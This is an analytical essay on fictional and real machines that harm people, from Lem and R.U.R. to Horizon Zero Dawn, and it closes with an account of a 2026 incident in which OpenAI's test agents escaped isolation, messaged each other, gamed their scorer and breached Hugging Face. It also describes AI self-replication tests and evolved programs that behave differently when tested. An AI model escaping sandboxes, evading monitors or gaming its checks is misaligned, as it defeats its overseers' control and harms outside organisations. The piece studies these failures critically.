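Lem's novel follows the crew of a spaceship, the *Invincible*, who land on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to another ship. They find its crew dead and encounter clouds of tiny metal "flies" that join into swarms and erase human and computer memories with powerful magnetic fields. Lauda, a biologist, suggests that the flies descend from robots on an alien ship that landed millions of years ago. With nobody to serve, the robots competed for energy and materials. Large, clever machines lost to small ones that needed little more than sunlight, and the small ones also wiped out animal life on land.

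Lauda is guessing, and Lem says little about how the flies reproduce, but the guess is biologically sound. Evolution doesn't inherently favor intelligence, which uses energy. The flies have no plans and don't hate anyone. They destroy people much as they once destroyed rival machines, and the first officer, Rohan, comes to think it absurd to take revenge on them.

Hogan drew on the NASA study for *Code of the Lifemaker*. The study had already drawn on Hogan, since Freitas and Gilbreath cite a 1979 work of his, presumably *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, when they warn of a "totally uncontrolled experiment" in machine consciousness. In the prologue of *Code of the Lifemaker*, radiation from an exploding star damages an automated alien ship, which lands on Saturn's moon Titan and sets up factories with corrupted programs. A million years later, Titan has forests of machinery, robot animals and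 an intelligent robot people with kings, priests and heretics. The humans who arrive are more dangerous than the robots, because some of them want to exploit the robots as cheap industry.

Reynolds's greenfly take planets apart and rebuild the material as swarms of small habitats full of plants. They spread from star to star until people have to flee ahead of them. They are the only machines of the five built for terraforming, and each habitat they build is reasonable in itself. But they have no rule for when to stop or which planets to leave alone, so they could do all this even if they copied themselves without error.

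Only two of the five stories, Lem's and Hogan's, involve evolution in the ordinary sense. In "Second Variety", the machines gradually change through design, and in the other two they multiply without needing to change.

### From replication to hostility

The stories have left behind an argument that people sometimes apply to real machines:

1. A machine that has to last for centuries on another world will need to replicate.
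2. Replicators make errors in copying, and their descendants inherit some of them.
3. Altered machines that make more copies will become more common.
4. In time, most machines will therefore put their own multiplication ahead of the work people gave them.
5. Such machines will be hostile to people.

The premise that terraforming machines must copy themselves is doubtful. A machine that repairs itself can last a long time without making copies, and designers who want thousands of machines can build a factory that produces machines unable to replicate. Replication appeals to designers more because it is cheap than because it is necessary.

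Any physical copier makes some errors, but its designers largely control how many. Most errors that get through will be useless, because a random change to a complicated machine usually breaks it. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the grid version of von Neumann's self-copying machine as highly susceptible to signal errors.

Software provides direct evidence for the third premise. In 1991 the ecologist Tom Ray published results from Tierra, a system in which small programs competed for memory and processing time to copy themselves, with occasional errors. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, recounts how the programs became faster and more efficient at copying. Parasites that nobody had designed also appeared. These programs were too short to reproduce on their own and used their neighbours' code to do it. But all systems of this kind have levelled off after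 an initial burst of novelty, and none has kept producing new forms in anything like the way life on Earth has.

Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, argues that an AI able to replicate and vary would take part in natural selection and could spread beyond human control. That risk depends on who does the selecting. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. They distinguish breeding, where people choose which programs reproduce, from an ecosystem, where programs vary and compete without anyone choosing. The essay, a reply to them, supports the evolutionary approach but, as its title indicates, disputes that AI will soon escape its breeders. Terraforming machines are much more dangerous than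 laboratory software in this respect, because their breeders are light years away.

The fourth premise is strong if nobody is choosing. Freitas and Gilbreath give the simplest case, a machine that neglects its other tasks to copy itself. Its copies do the same and soon outnumber the other machines. The report then describes machines that help their own kind and dismantle others, machines that fake signs of kinship to get repaired, and machines that detect the fakes. It also allows for machines that help unrelated neighbours likely to help them in return.

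Selection can also work against the controls people impose. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Charles Ofria, a developer of Avida, a successor to Tierra, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. After a while the copying rate began to climb anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's distinctive inputs. These tiny programs had no understanding of the test. Mutants that happened to stall in it survived, and their descendants took over.

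*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, describes Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's view that AI systems have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. This argument may be reassuring about AI models that companies train, but it doesn't apply to Lem's flies, which natural selection did produce.

The last premise is the weakest. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and attacking people is seldom the best way to do that. Hogan's robots mostly farm, trade and argue about religion. But machines can harm colonists without being hostile if both need the same things. Taylor and Dorin compare evolving replicators to invasive species and suggest that even very simple ones could threaten human survival by using up materials, energy and space. On a world with a thin artificial atmosphere and little worked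 metal, a colony would be an obvious source of both. The argument would be sounder if it ended with "competitors" instead of "hostile", and the example of greenfly shows that it wouldn't need the premises about evolution.

Slow copying also makes evolution slow. A factory that takes a year to copy itself goes through at most a thousand generations in a thousand years, while bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through that many in two weeks. Lem and Hogan were right to give their machines a million years or more to evolve. Colonists who arrive after three centuries have more to fear from a bad stopping rule, or from a machine that redesigns itself, than from evolution.

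### Real replicators in 2026

Nobody has built anything like NASA's factory. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin called a general-purpose physical replicator that gathers all its own raw materials "a distant dream", and there is no sign that anyone has come close since. The Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports that General Dynamics, a defence company, produced preliminary designs and models for a self-replicating system.

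Existing devices depend on people for nearly everything. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University built a small tower of motorised cubes that could assemble a second tower, as long as somebody supplied the cubes. The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing the same year, prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owners add the motors and electronics and put it together. RepRaps have changed a great deal because owners alter the designs and share the versions they like, so people select which changes later printers inherit.

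Software copies itself far more easily. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. To limit it, he had the worm check whether a machine already had a copy. But he also designed it to install itself one time in seven even if the answer was yes, in case administrators faked the answer to keep it out. That was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of computers became extremely slow. Every copy followed the rule Morris had written, without mutating.

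AI models are files, so any computer can copy one exactly. It is harder to establish whether a model can copy itself unaided. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models, from Meta and Alibaba, started a working copy of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively, when given the tools and told to do so. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute individually tested the steps a model would need to take to spread outside a laboratory, such as renting computers and copying its own files. The best models managed many of these steps but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may have overcome these weaknesses.

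A model that copied itself in this way would be a replicator without heritable change, like the Morris worm, so each copy would have the same abilities and faults as the original. That would change if the model also retrained its copies or designed their successors, as the factories do in "Second Variety". In 2020 Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific work on machines that design their own offspring. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, but people still decide which versions to keep.

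## Machines that rebel for reasons of their own

In the strict sense, a machine rebels when it understands what people want from it, can do it, and refuses because of its own interests or judgement. Few of the machines discussed so far qualify. Speedy couldn't reach the selenium, the Vardy were following orders, and Lem's flies never understood what anyone wanted. The swans in *Ventus* come closest. Even a violent uprising doesn't count if someone else has taken control of the machines, as happens to the android workers who devastate Mars in *Star Trek: Picard* (2020).

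A machine that refuses to work looks much like one that has broken, and the managers in Karel Čapek's play mistake their robots' refusal for a breakdown.

### How the robots of *R.U.R.* changed

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, is set on an island where a company makes artificial workers from a substance resembling living flesh. Harry Domin, the general manager, explains that their designer left out everything that doesn't help with work, such as playing the piano or feeling happy. A robot costs 150 dollars, lasts about twenty years and can't have children. Helena Glory arrives on behalf of the Humanity League to liberate the robots, and later marries Domin.

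Even at this stage, a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a flaw in the mechanism, and send the robot to the stamping mill to be destroyed, but Helena suspects it is a kind of revolt.

Ten years later Radius, the robot in charge of the library, smashes some statues. He tells Helena that he won't work for her, doesn't want a master, and wants to be master over people. Dr Gall, the company's head of physiology, tests him by sticking a needle in his hand and telling him the mill will grind him to powder. Radius's heart flutters with fear, and Gall decides that the outburst was not an ordinary cramp. Radius meets the strict definition because he understands his work and can do it, but objects to having a master.

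Gall knows why the robots rebelled, because three years earlier he had secretly begun altering a few hundred of them, mainly by increasing their "irritability". Helena had begged him to give them souls because she thought robots who were a little more human couldn't hate people. When she finally confesses this, Domin replies, "Nobody can hate man more than man."

By then, American workers had started smashing the robots that took their jobs, and other people had given the robots firearms to fight back. Governments then bought robots as soldiers. An opinion piece in Common Dreams that compares the play with today's AI companies blames manufacturers for arming the robots, but Helena says only that "the people" did it. Before any revolt reaches the island, she reads in a newspaper that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians, evidently on their commander's orders.

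When a mail boat arrives exactly on time, the managers drink to punctuality and assume that the revolt is over. The boat carries only bales of the robots' manifesto. In it, the robots call humans enemies and parasites, less intelligent and weaker than themselves. They order every robot to kill all human beings, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work, because "Work must not be stopped." They don't ask for wages or rest, and they intend to keep doing the same work without human employers.

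### Gall's experiment or the number of robots?

Gall blames himself for the revolt. Busman, the business manager, disagrees. He calculates that the few hundred altered robots are only about one in a million, too few to have made any difference. He thinks the company made too many robots because customers ordered them, and that the robots were bound to win once they were stronger than people.

Čapek's figures roughly fit Busman's calculation. Eight million robots die in the year after the revolt. If robots last twenty years and their ages are evenly spread, that implies a population of about 160 million robots, and 300 altered ones would be about two in a million.

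A revolt doesn't need many leaders. In David Wyllie's fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Gall mentions that Damon, the best of his altered robots, was sold to a firm in Le Havre, where the first robot union appears. The 1923 version omits Damon and so loses the best clue that Gall's experiment caused the revolt, although Radius still leads the attack on the island. Gall's experiment helps explain why the revolt began, and Busman's numbers help explain why it succeeds.

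It is also doubtful that most of the robots rebel. A few hundred may, but the rest are the ordinary kind, which nobody altered and which the managers describe as having no will of its own. These robots earlier massacred civilians on a commander's orders, and they may now be killing everyone only because they are following a manifesto instead.

### Why the robots' victory fails

The managers think they can bargain with the manuscript containing the formula for making robots. Busman proposes exchanging it for safe passage on a warship, and his colleagues agree. But Helena burned both copies that morning. Women had stopped having children, apparently because robots had made people unnecessary, and she wanted to put an end to the factory. Busman then offers the robots half a billion in cash, although one of his colleagues had remarked ten years earlier that there was nothing a robot would want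 to buy. He touches the fence that the engineers have electrified and dies.

The robots spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room left for the goods they have made for future generations, but they can't make new robots because their machines now produce only shapeless flesh. Radius offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula, which Alquist never knew. When Alquist asks why they killed everybody, Radius answers that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings" and tells him to read history.

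Like Butler's machines, the robots needed people to reproduce, but overlooked this. Čapek leaves some hope. Two robots, Primus and another Helena, each offer to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

### Two revolts without a massacre

In Ken MacLeod's trilogy *The Corporation Wars* (2016–2017), the rebels are prospecting robots owned by companies in another star system. One of them, Seba, becomes conscious during a dispute with a rival company's robot, as each tries to predict what the other will do and has to include itself in the prediction. The conscious robots refuse to go back to being property. The companies fight them with dead terrorists from the far left and far right, whom they have revived as software. These soldiers are also forced to serve, so they have much the same complaint as the robots.

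Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017) is a useful counterexample to the plot of *R.U.R.*, although it is about exploring a planet rather than terraforming one. Its narrator is a security guard, part machine and part cloned tissue, that a company hires out to expeditions. Each guard has a governor module that punishes disobedience, but the narrator has secretly disabled its own. It calls itself Murderbot because it once killed dozens of people during what it believes was a malfunction. Since disabling the module, it has spent most of its time watching television serials.

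Murderbot no longer has to protect its clients, a small survey team, but it does so when a rival group tries to kill them. When the attackers fit it with a device that will make it turn on the team, it shoots itself before it can harm them. The clients later buy it to free it, but it slips away because it doesn't want anyone, even kind people, deciding what it should want.

### The argument from grievance

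These plots rest on an argument that the authors seldom spell out:

1. The machines have experiences, so people can treat them well or badly.
2. Forcing them to work wrongs them.
3. They come to see that it does.
4. Violence is their way out.
5. They will therefore turn on their owners.

A machine doesn't need experiences to work. Rossum's robots began with hardly any, and Gall started to add pain "for industrial reasons", because robots who felt none kept breaking their fingers in machinery. Whether a computer could have experiences remains an open question. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

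The second premise depends on what the machine wants. Forced labour wrongs people partly because they would rather be doing something else, and a designer might build a machine with no such preference. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that this could make matters worse, because it would be wrong to create a being with human-like abilities but too little self-respect to mind serving. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2010 that people should avoid the problem by never building machines to which they would owe anything. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, a machine could be badly wronged and never rebel, so the absence of a revolt would not show that people had treated it well.

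A robot could also recognize a wrong without resenting it. To convince Helena that his typist, Sulla, is a robot, Domin orders another robot to have her cut open. Sulla understands what would happen and has no objection. She could have read every book in Radius's library and still not have rebelled, because nobody had given her anything that would make her angry about what she learned. People resent confinement because they evolved to, but a machine would have to get its resentment from somewhere else. Gall is necessary to the plot of *R.U.R.* because his alterations supply that resentment.

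*All Systems Red* challenges the fourth premise most strongly. Murderbot has experiences, knows the company has wronged it, and has guns built into its arms. But it wants privacy and television, and killing people would only draw attention. Its half-hearted work also resembles how powerless people have often behaved. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), a study of a Malaysian village, the anthropologist James C. Scott described how poor peasants dragged their feet, stole small things and pretended not to understand, because open revolt was usually suicidal.

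On a terraformed world, however, peaceful resistance by the machines may be no safer for the colonists than violence. If the machines that make the air went on strike, everyone would suffocate without being attacked. The argument would not need its fourth premise for such a colony.

### Slavery, labour and empire

Many critics would say that testing these premises against real machines misses the point, because the robots stand for people. Much in *R.U.R.* supports this reading. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the unpaid labour that serfs owed their lords. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" its robots, Domin corrects her, saying that robots are bought and sold. He dreams of an aristocracy living on the work of "millions of mechanical slaves". The robots' appeal to the robots of the world echoes the *Communist Manifesto*, and Čapek wrote the play three years after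 the Russian Revolution.

The colonial parallel is just as close. Once Domin believes the revolt has failed, he plans to open a factory in every country and make robots of different colours, with different languages so that they can't understand one another. People will train them to hate robots from other factories, so that they never unite again. Colonial governments used much the same method to divide the people they ruled.

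Kevin LaGrandeur, a literary scholar, traces the "artificial slave" back to Aristotle, who remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. In LaGrandeur's account, people want such a servant because it is more powerful than they are, and fear it for the same reason. Despina Kakoudaki, in *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014), examines how makers build servitude into the robot's body, so that its servitude seems to follow from its design. Gregory Jerome Hampton compares the robots of American fiction with the slaves of American history, whose owners also feared revolt. John Rieder argues in *Colonialism and the Emergence of Science Fiction* (2008) that the genre took shape at the height of European empire and often put its readers in the position of the colonised.

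Together, these critics can explain why fictional machines resemble resentful servants, which an engineer can't. A digging machine has no technical need for a face, a name or a wish for revenge. But a society that has lived on forced labour has good reason to expect hatred from its servants, and might well imagine robots hating their owners too. This reading suits terraforming stories particularly well, because robots that have worked a planet for centuries know it better than anyone else, including the strangers who arrive with a deed of ownership.

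Čapek seems to have agreed at least that the play was about human beings. When George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed it in London, he replied that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. If so, critics are right to look for serfs and factory workers in the play, and it is poor evidence of how machines will behave.

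### What a grievance hides

Some AI researchers object to this plot because a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or hating people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines inspecting a program and finding that it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious wouldn't change the prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms. A machine may also resist being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its job.

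The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" and Reynolds's greenfly are dangerous but have no complaint about their treatment. Even in *R.U.R.*, obedient robots have killed 700,000 people before the rebels reach the island. Readers who expect a grievance may look for the wrong warning signs, such as sullenness or talk of freedom, or conclude that kindness will keep them safe. Helena reasons this way in *R.U.R.*, and her kindness produces the revolt's leaders.

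The Common Dreams writer compares Gall's altered robots to recent AI models that have "gone rogue", and mentions an OpenAI loss-of-control incident, presumably the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But METR investigated that attack and judged that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored, which is closer to reward hacking than to Radius's revolt.

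The critics and the researchers can both be right, because the critics are explaining where the plot came from while the researchers are asking what machines will do. If machines turned out to have experiences, people might have a duty to treat them kindly, but kindness wouldn't protect anyone from a machine with a badly specified goal.

### Something to bargain with

Giving the machine a motive makes it a character that can argue back, and perhaps gives the colonists a way to save themselves. No offer could have made Grumbler stop shooting, but Radius wants something, so he and the people each try to make a deal.

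The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two sides in a dispute should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. In an invented example, robots and colonists both claim a planet worth 100 to whoever controls it. The robots have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. If they fight, the robots can expect 60 − 15 = 45 and the colonists 40 − 15 = 25. Both sides would therefore do better under any agreement that gives the robots between 45 and 75 and the colonists the rest.

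Fearon also explained that such agreements can fail because neither side can trust the other to keep its word later. Busman intends to hand over the formula, sail out of range and have the ship's guns blow up the factory. Domin insists on an honest sale, but the robots cannot know which man will get his way. The robots would also have no further use for the people once they had the formula. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a legal remedy for real AI systems in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They argue that the right to own property and make enforceable contracts would give such systems a peaceful way to get what they want, and so less reason to fight.

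A machine can bargain without having a grievance. The Gadmeer's ship in "Scorched Earth" resents nobody, but it can talk, and its spokesman finds the Enkarans another planet. This works partly because the ship's goal allows more than one acceptable outcome. The humanoids can talk too, but Underhill has nothing to offer them because their only goal is to keep him safe.

A writer who gives a machine a motive has to explain where the motive came from, and the easiest explanation is that the machine has become a person. The colonists then have to work out how to treat somebody, rather than how to design a machine. Rohan doesn't have this problem with the mechanical flies in Lem's *The Invincible*, because he can't wrong them or make peace with them. In the end he leaves them the planet.

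## Owners, saboteurs and cover-ups behind the machine

In some stories, a person is to blame when a machine kills colonists. Someone sold the machine with no means of stopping it, secretly reprogrammed it, or used it to hide a crime. The survivors usually conclude that the machine has turned on them, but destroying it leaves the real cause in place and sometimes helps the culprit.

### Sold without a way in

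*Horizon Zero Dawn* takes place in the American West about a thousand years from now. Tribes armed with bows and spears live among huge robots shaped like animals. The robots used to leave people alone, but they have become aggressive, and deadlier kinds have appeared. The tribes call this change the Derangement. One king decided the Sun was angry and sacrificed captives to it. Aloy, the young hunter the player controls, pieces together a different explanation from recordings in the ruins.

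In the 2060s, Faro Automated Solutions sold armies robots that could build more of themselves, so losses in battle hardly mattered. In an emergency the robots could turn living matter into fuel, so an enemy couldn't stop them by cutting their supply lines. Their encryption was practically unbreakable, so nobody could hijack them. These features were useful in war, but they also ruled out the obvious ways to stop a robot that no longer obeys, which are to wear it down, cut off its fuel or get into its controls. When one swarm stopped responding to orders, the company's owner, Ted Faro, called in Elisabet Sobeck, a scientist who had left when he moved into weapons. He had to admit to her that he hadn't kept a way in for himself.

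Sobeck worked out that the swarm would consume all life on Earth in little more than a year, while breaking the encryption would take about fifty, so nobody then alive could be saved. She designed Zero Dawn, an underground system run by an artificial intelligence called GAIA, to outlast the extinction, finish breaking the codes, shut the robots down and restore life from stored DNA. GAIA is therefore a terraforming system for Earth. Meanwhile, commanders told the public that Zero Dawn was a weapon that would win the war if people could hold out until it was ready. Huge numbers of people died fighting in the belief that it would save them, though their leaders knew it wouldn't.

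Faro could have prevented all this by keeping a backdoor into his robots, and his customers could have refused to buy robots without one. One argument for his choice is that an enemy might steal any key the maker holds. But he could still have kept other limits. If the robots had run only on fuel delivered by truck, they would have stopped soon after deliveries ended, even if nobody could hijack them.

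To hide what he had done, Faro erased the archive meant to teach the new humans their history and killed Sobeck's leading colleagues. He claimed that knowledge had ruined humanity and that the next people should start innocent. Without the archive, the tribes could explain the robots only as the work of gods and demons, so Faro also shares the blame for the king's sacrifices.

### How dividing GAIA created a new danger

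GAIA's designers divided its work among nine functions. One managed the air, another the oceans, and another, HEPHAESTUS, built the animal-like robots. If GAIA's first attempt produced a world where life couldn't last, a function called HADES would take control, wipe out the life there and return the planet to GAIA for another try. The designers presumably kept this job separate because a system built to care for living things might never kill them, even when it had to.

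The arrangement worked for centuries. About twenty years before the game begins, a signal of unknown origin turned the functions into independent minds. HADES set out to exterminate life on a healthy planet. GAIA destroyed itself to stop it, but HADES escaped, and nothing controlled the other functions any longer. HEPHAESTUS went on building robots, and because people hunted robots for parts, it began to build ones that hunted people, a change called the Derangement.

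Both functions could become dangerous without a new goal. The full rule, "wipe out life if the attempt has failed", is sensible. As far as the game explains, though, HADES could only do the wiping out and depended on the system around it to judge whether the attempt had failed. Likewise, HEPHAESTUS could build robots safely only while GAIA could weigh the needs of robots against those of people.

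An undivided GAIA might have failed in other ways, but no part of it would have had extinction as its only purpose. HADES also had to be able to overrule GAIA to be of any use after a failure, so when it activated at the wrong time, the only way GAIA could find to stop it was to blow itself up. Perrow warned in his theory of normal accidents that safety devices add new ways to fail, and HADES is a clear fictional example.

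A safer design might have made HADES wait until the functions managing plants and animals confirmed that these were dying. But those functions could then have blocked a reset the planet needed, and a signal that reached all nine functions at once might have corrupted their answers too.

The sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), traces the signal to an AI called Nemesis. Wealthy space colonists made Nemesis by copying their own minds, then locked it away. It is a rebel in the strict sense because it hates its makers, but their treatment of it caused that hatred.

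### A drill, a shipyard and an abandoned station

In "Home Soil", the terraformers on Velara III have found crystals that give off irregular patterns of light. They have considered whether the crystals might be alive, but their director, Kurt Mandl, has insisted on continuing the work, which involves draining a thin layer of salty water under the surface. The water conducts electricity and links the crystals into a single mind, so draining it takes that mind apart. The crystals rewrite the software of a laser drill, which kills an engineer named Arthur Malencon and then fires at Data, the android officer who comes to inspect it. Data finds that somebody has reprogrammed the drill, and the staff come under suspicion before the crystals do. Captain Picard eventually negotiates with the crystals, returns the one his crew took aboard, and puts the planet under quarantine.

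*Star Trek: Picard* begins fourteen years after android workers called synths lowered Mars's defences and attacked its shipyards, killing 92,143 people. The synths had been building ships there to evacuate the Romulans, whose sun was about to explode. A Romulan secret society, the Zhat Vash, had reprogrammed them because it believed that artificial minds would one day destroy all life. Unaware of the sabotage, the Federation abandoned the evacuation and banned synthetic life. Commodore Oh, a Zhat Vash agent, became head of Starfleet security, so the officer who should have uncovered the plot was part of it. Raffi Musiker, Picard's former aide, had suspected the Romulans early on, but nobody with the power to investigate would listen.

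The culprit in Martha Wells's *Rogue Protocol* (2018) is GrayCris, a company whose people tried to kill the survey team in *All Systems Red*. Murderbot travels to a terraforming station that GrayCris has abandoned and finds that the terraforming was a cover for illegally digging up alien remains. GrayCris had left the station to fall into the planet's atmosphere and burn up with the evidence, but another company claimed it, kept it from falling and sent inspectors. Combat robots attack the inspectors, who could easily have assumed that an old security system had mistaken them for intruders, much as Grumbler does in "I Made You". But two of their own bodyguards turn out to be working for GrayCris. Miki, the inspectors' robot, regards its owner as a friend and dies holding off a combat robot.

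| Work | Who could have stopped it | What blaming the machines would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "Home Soil" | Mandl, by reporting the crystals when his team first noticed them | He could repair the drill and carry on |
| *Picard* | Commodore Oh, or anyone who kept control of the defences away from the synths | The Zhat Vash gets its ban on artificial life |
| *Rogue Protocol* | GrayCris, at any point before it sent people to kill the inspectors | Nobody looks for an illegal dig |

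Mandl and GrayCris would use the machine to avoid questions about something else. The Zhat Vash went further and staged their attack so that the machines would be wrongly blamed. The setting also helped GrayCris, because people expect old machines to go wrong in an abandoned terraforming station, so an inspector's death there would hardly need explaining.

### The moral crumple zone

After real accidents, people often make the opposite mistake and blame a person instead of the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

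The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is one of her main cases. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water, a valve stuck open, and the operators then shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers reported "human error", but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

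Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how certification rules can determine in advance who is blamed. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A problem caused by the handover itself therefore counts as the pilot's failure rather than the software's. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane.

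The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 fits the pattern too. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish points out that the Volvo had its own automatic braking, which was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at a phone, but other people had decided that a bored person watching a road for hours would be an adequate safeguard.

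Blaming a machine, by contrast, damages the technology's reputation. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake", and lawsuits against the manufacturer followed. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, and that the public heard of them only after months of inquiry had traced the fault. So people blamed the computer, and therefore its manufacturer.

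Calling a failure a "rebellion" seems to protect the owner better than calling it a "defect." People who hear that a product was faulty naturally ask who made it, but if they hear that the robots rebelled, they can already blame the robots, which are said to have decided for themselves. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this kind of excuse, "blaming the computer," among the obstacles to holding anyone responsible for software.

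Mandl is an exception, since a malfunction would have suited him very well. He could repair a faulty drill, but he would lose the planet if it had native life. Owners presumably prefer whichever explanation harms them least, and blaming a rebellion protects them only if nobody asks who armed the rebels.

A court can also punish an operator but not a drill. Convicting her is unfair if others had more control, but she at least gets a chance to answer. When the Federation bans all synths, it punishes machines that had nothing to do with the attack on Mars, and the people who planned it keep their jobs.

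### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents (AI models that can act on a computer with little direction) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in isolated environments without internet access. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No person ordered the attack, so it is literally true that the machines did it. But the dates published by OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show how often people could have stepped in.

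| Date | What the agents did | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet, although the training setup allowed neither | One OpenAI team noticed both in late May |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff judged that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared software service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and testing resumed |
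| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI's monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests and then to connect its agents with the attack |

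OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack partly to models that cheated, kept working on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some tasks may have had no solution.

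Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then worked for days to make the scorer accept the cheating. OpenAI says most of them already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The version OpenAI was using made no such check, so their persistence gained them nothing.

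Some models recognised that they were attacking an outside company without permission and went ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the rest. It is hard to blame the setup alone, since it produced both responses.

OpenAI had shaped the models as well as the setup. It found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI had also left out protections that its public products have. In a later test, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into the systems around it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate what its July monitoring could have done, because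 the company improved the monitor during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June could easily become a moral crumple zone, because they had an alert and made the wrong choice. But another team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access a month earlier, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed. The company describes this as a weakness in how it passed on warnings and blames no individual in its public account, which is fairer than the treatment the operators at Three Mile Island received.

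Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests before release. According to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. A misconfigured test is the cause most like Faro's missing key, because the people who build the test can fix it without changing the model. But misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the breaches, because a model that reaches a real company by mistake might still notice and stop, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

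Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and hardly anyone has claimed otherwise. Faro didn't intend harm either. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have foreseen.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that his office argues the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. A loss of control is not necessarily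 a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. The IBTimes UK headline describes the agents as "rogue", although the lawsuit is against their owner.

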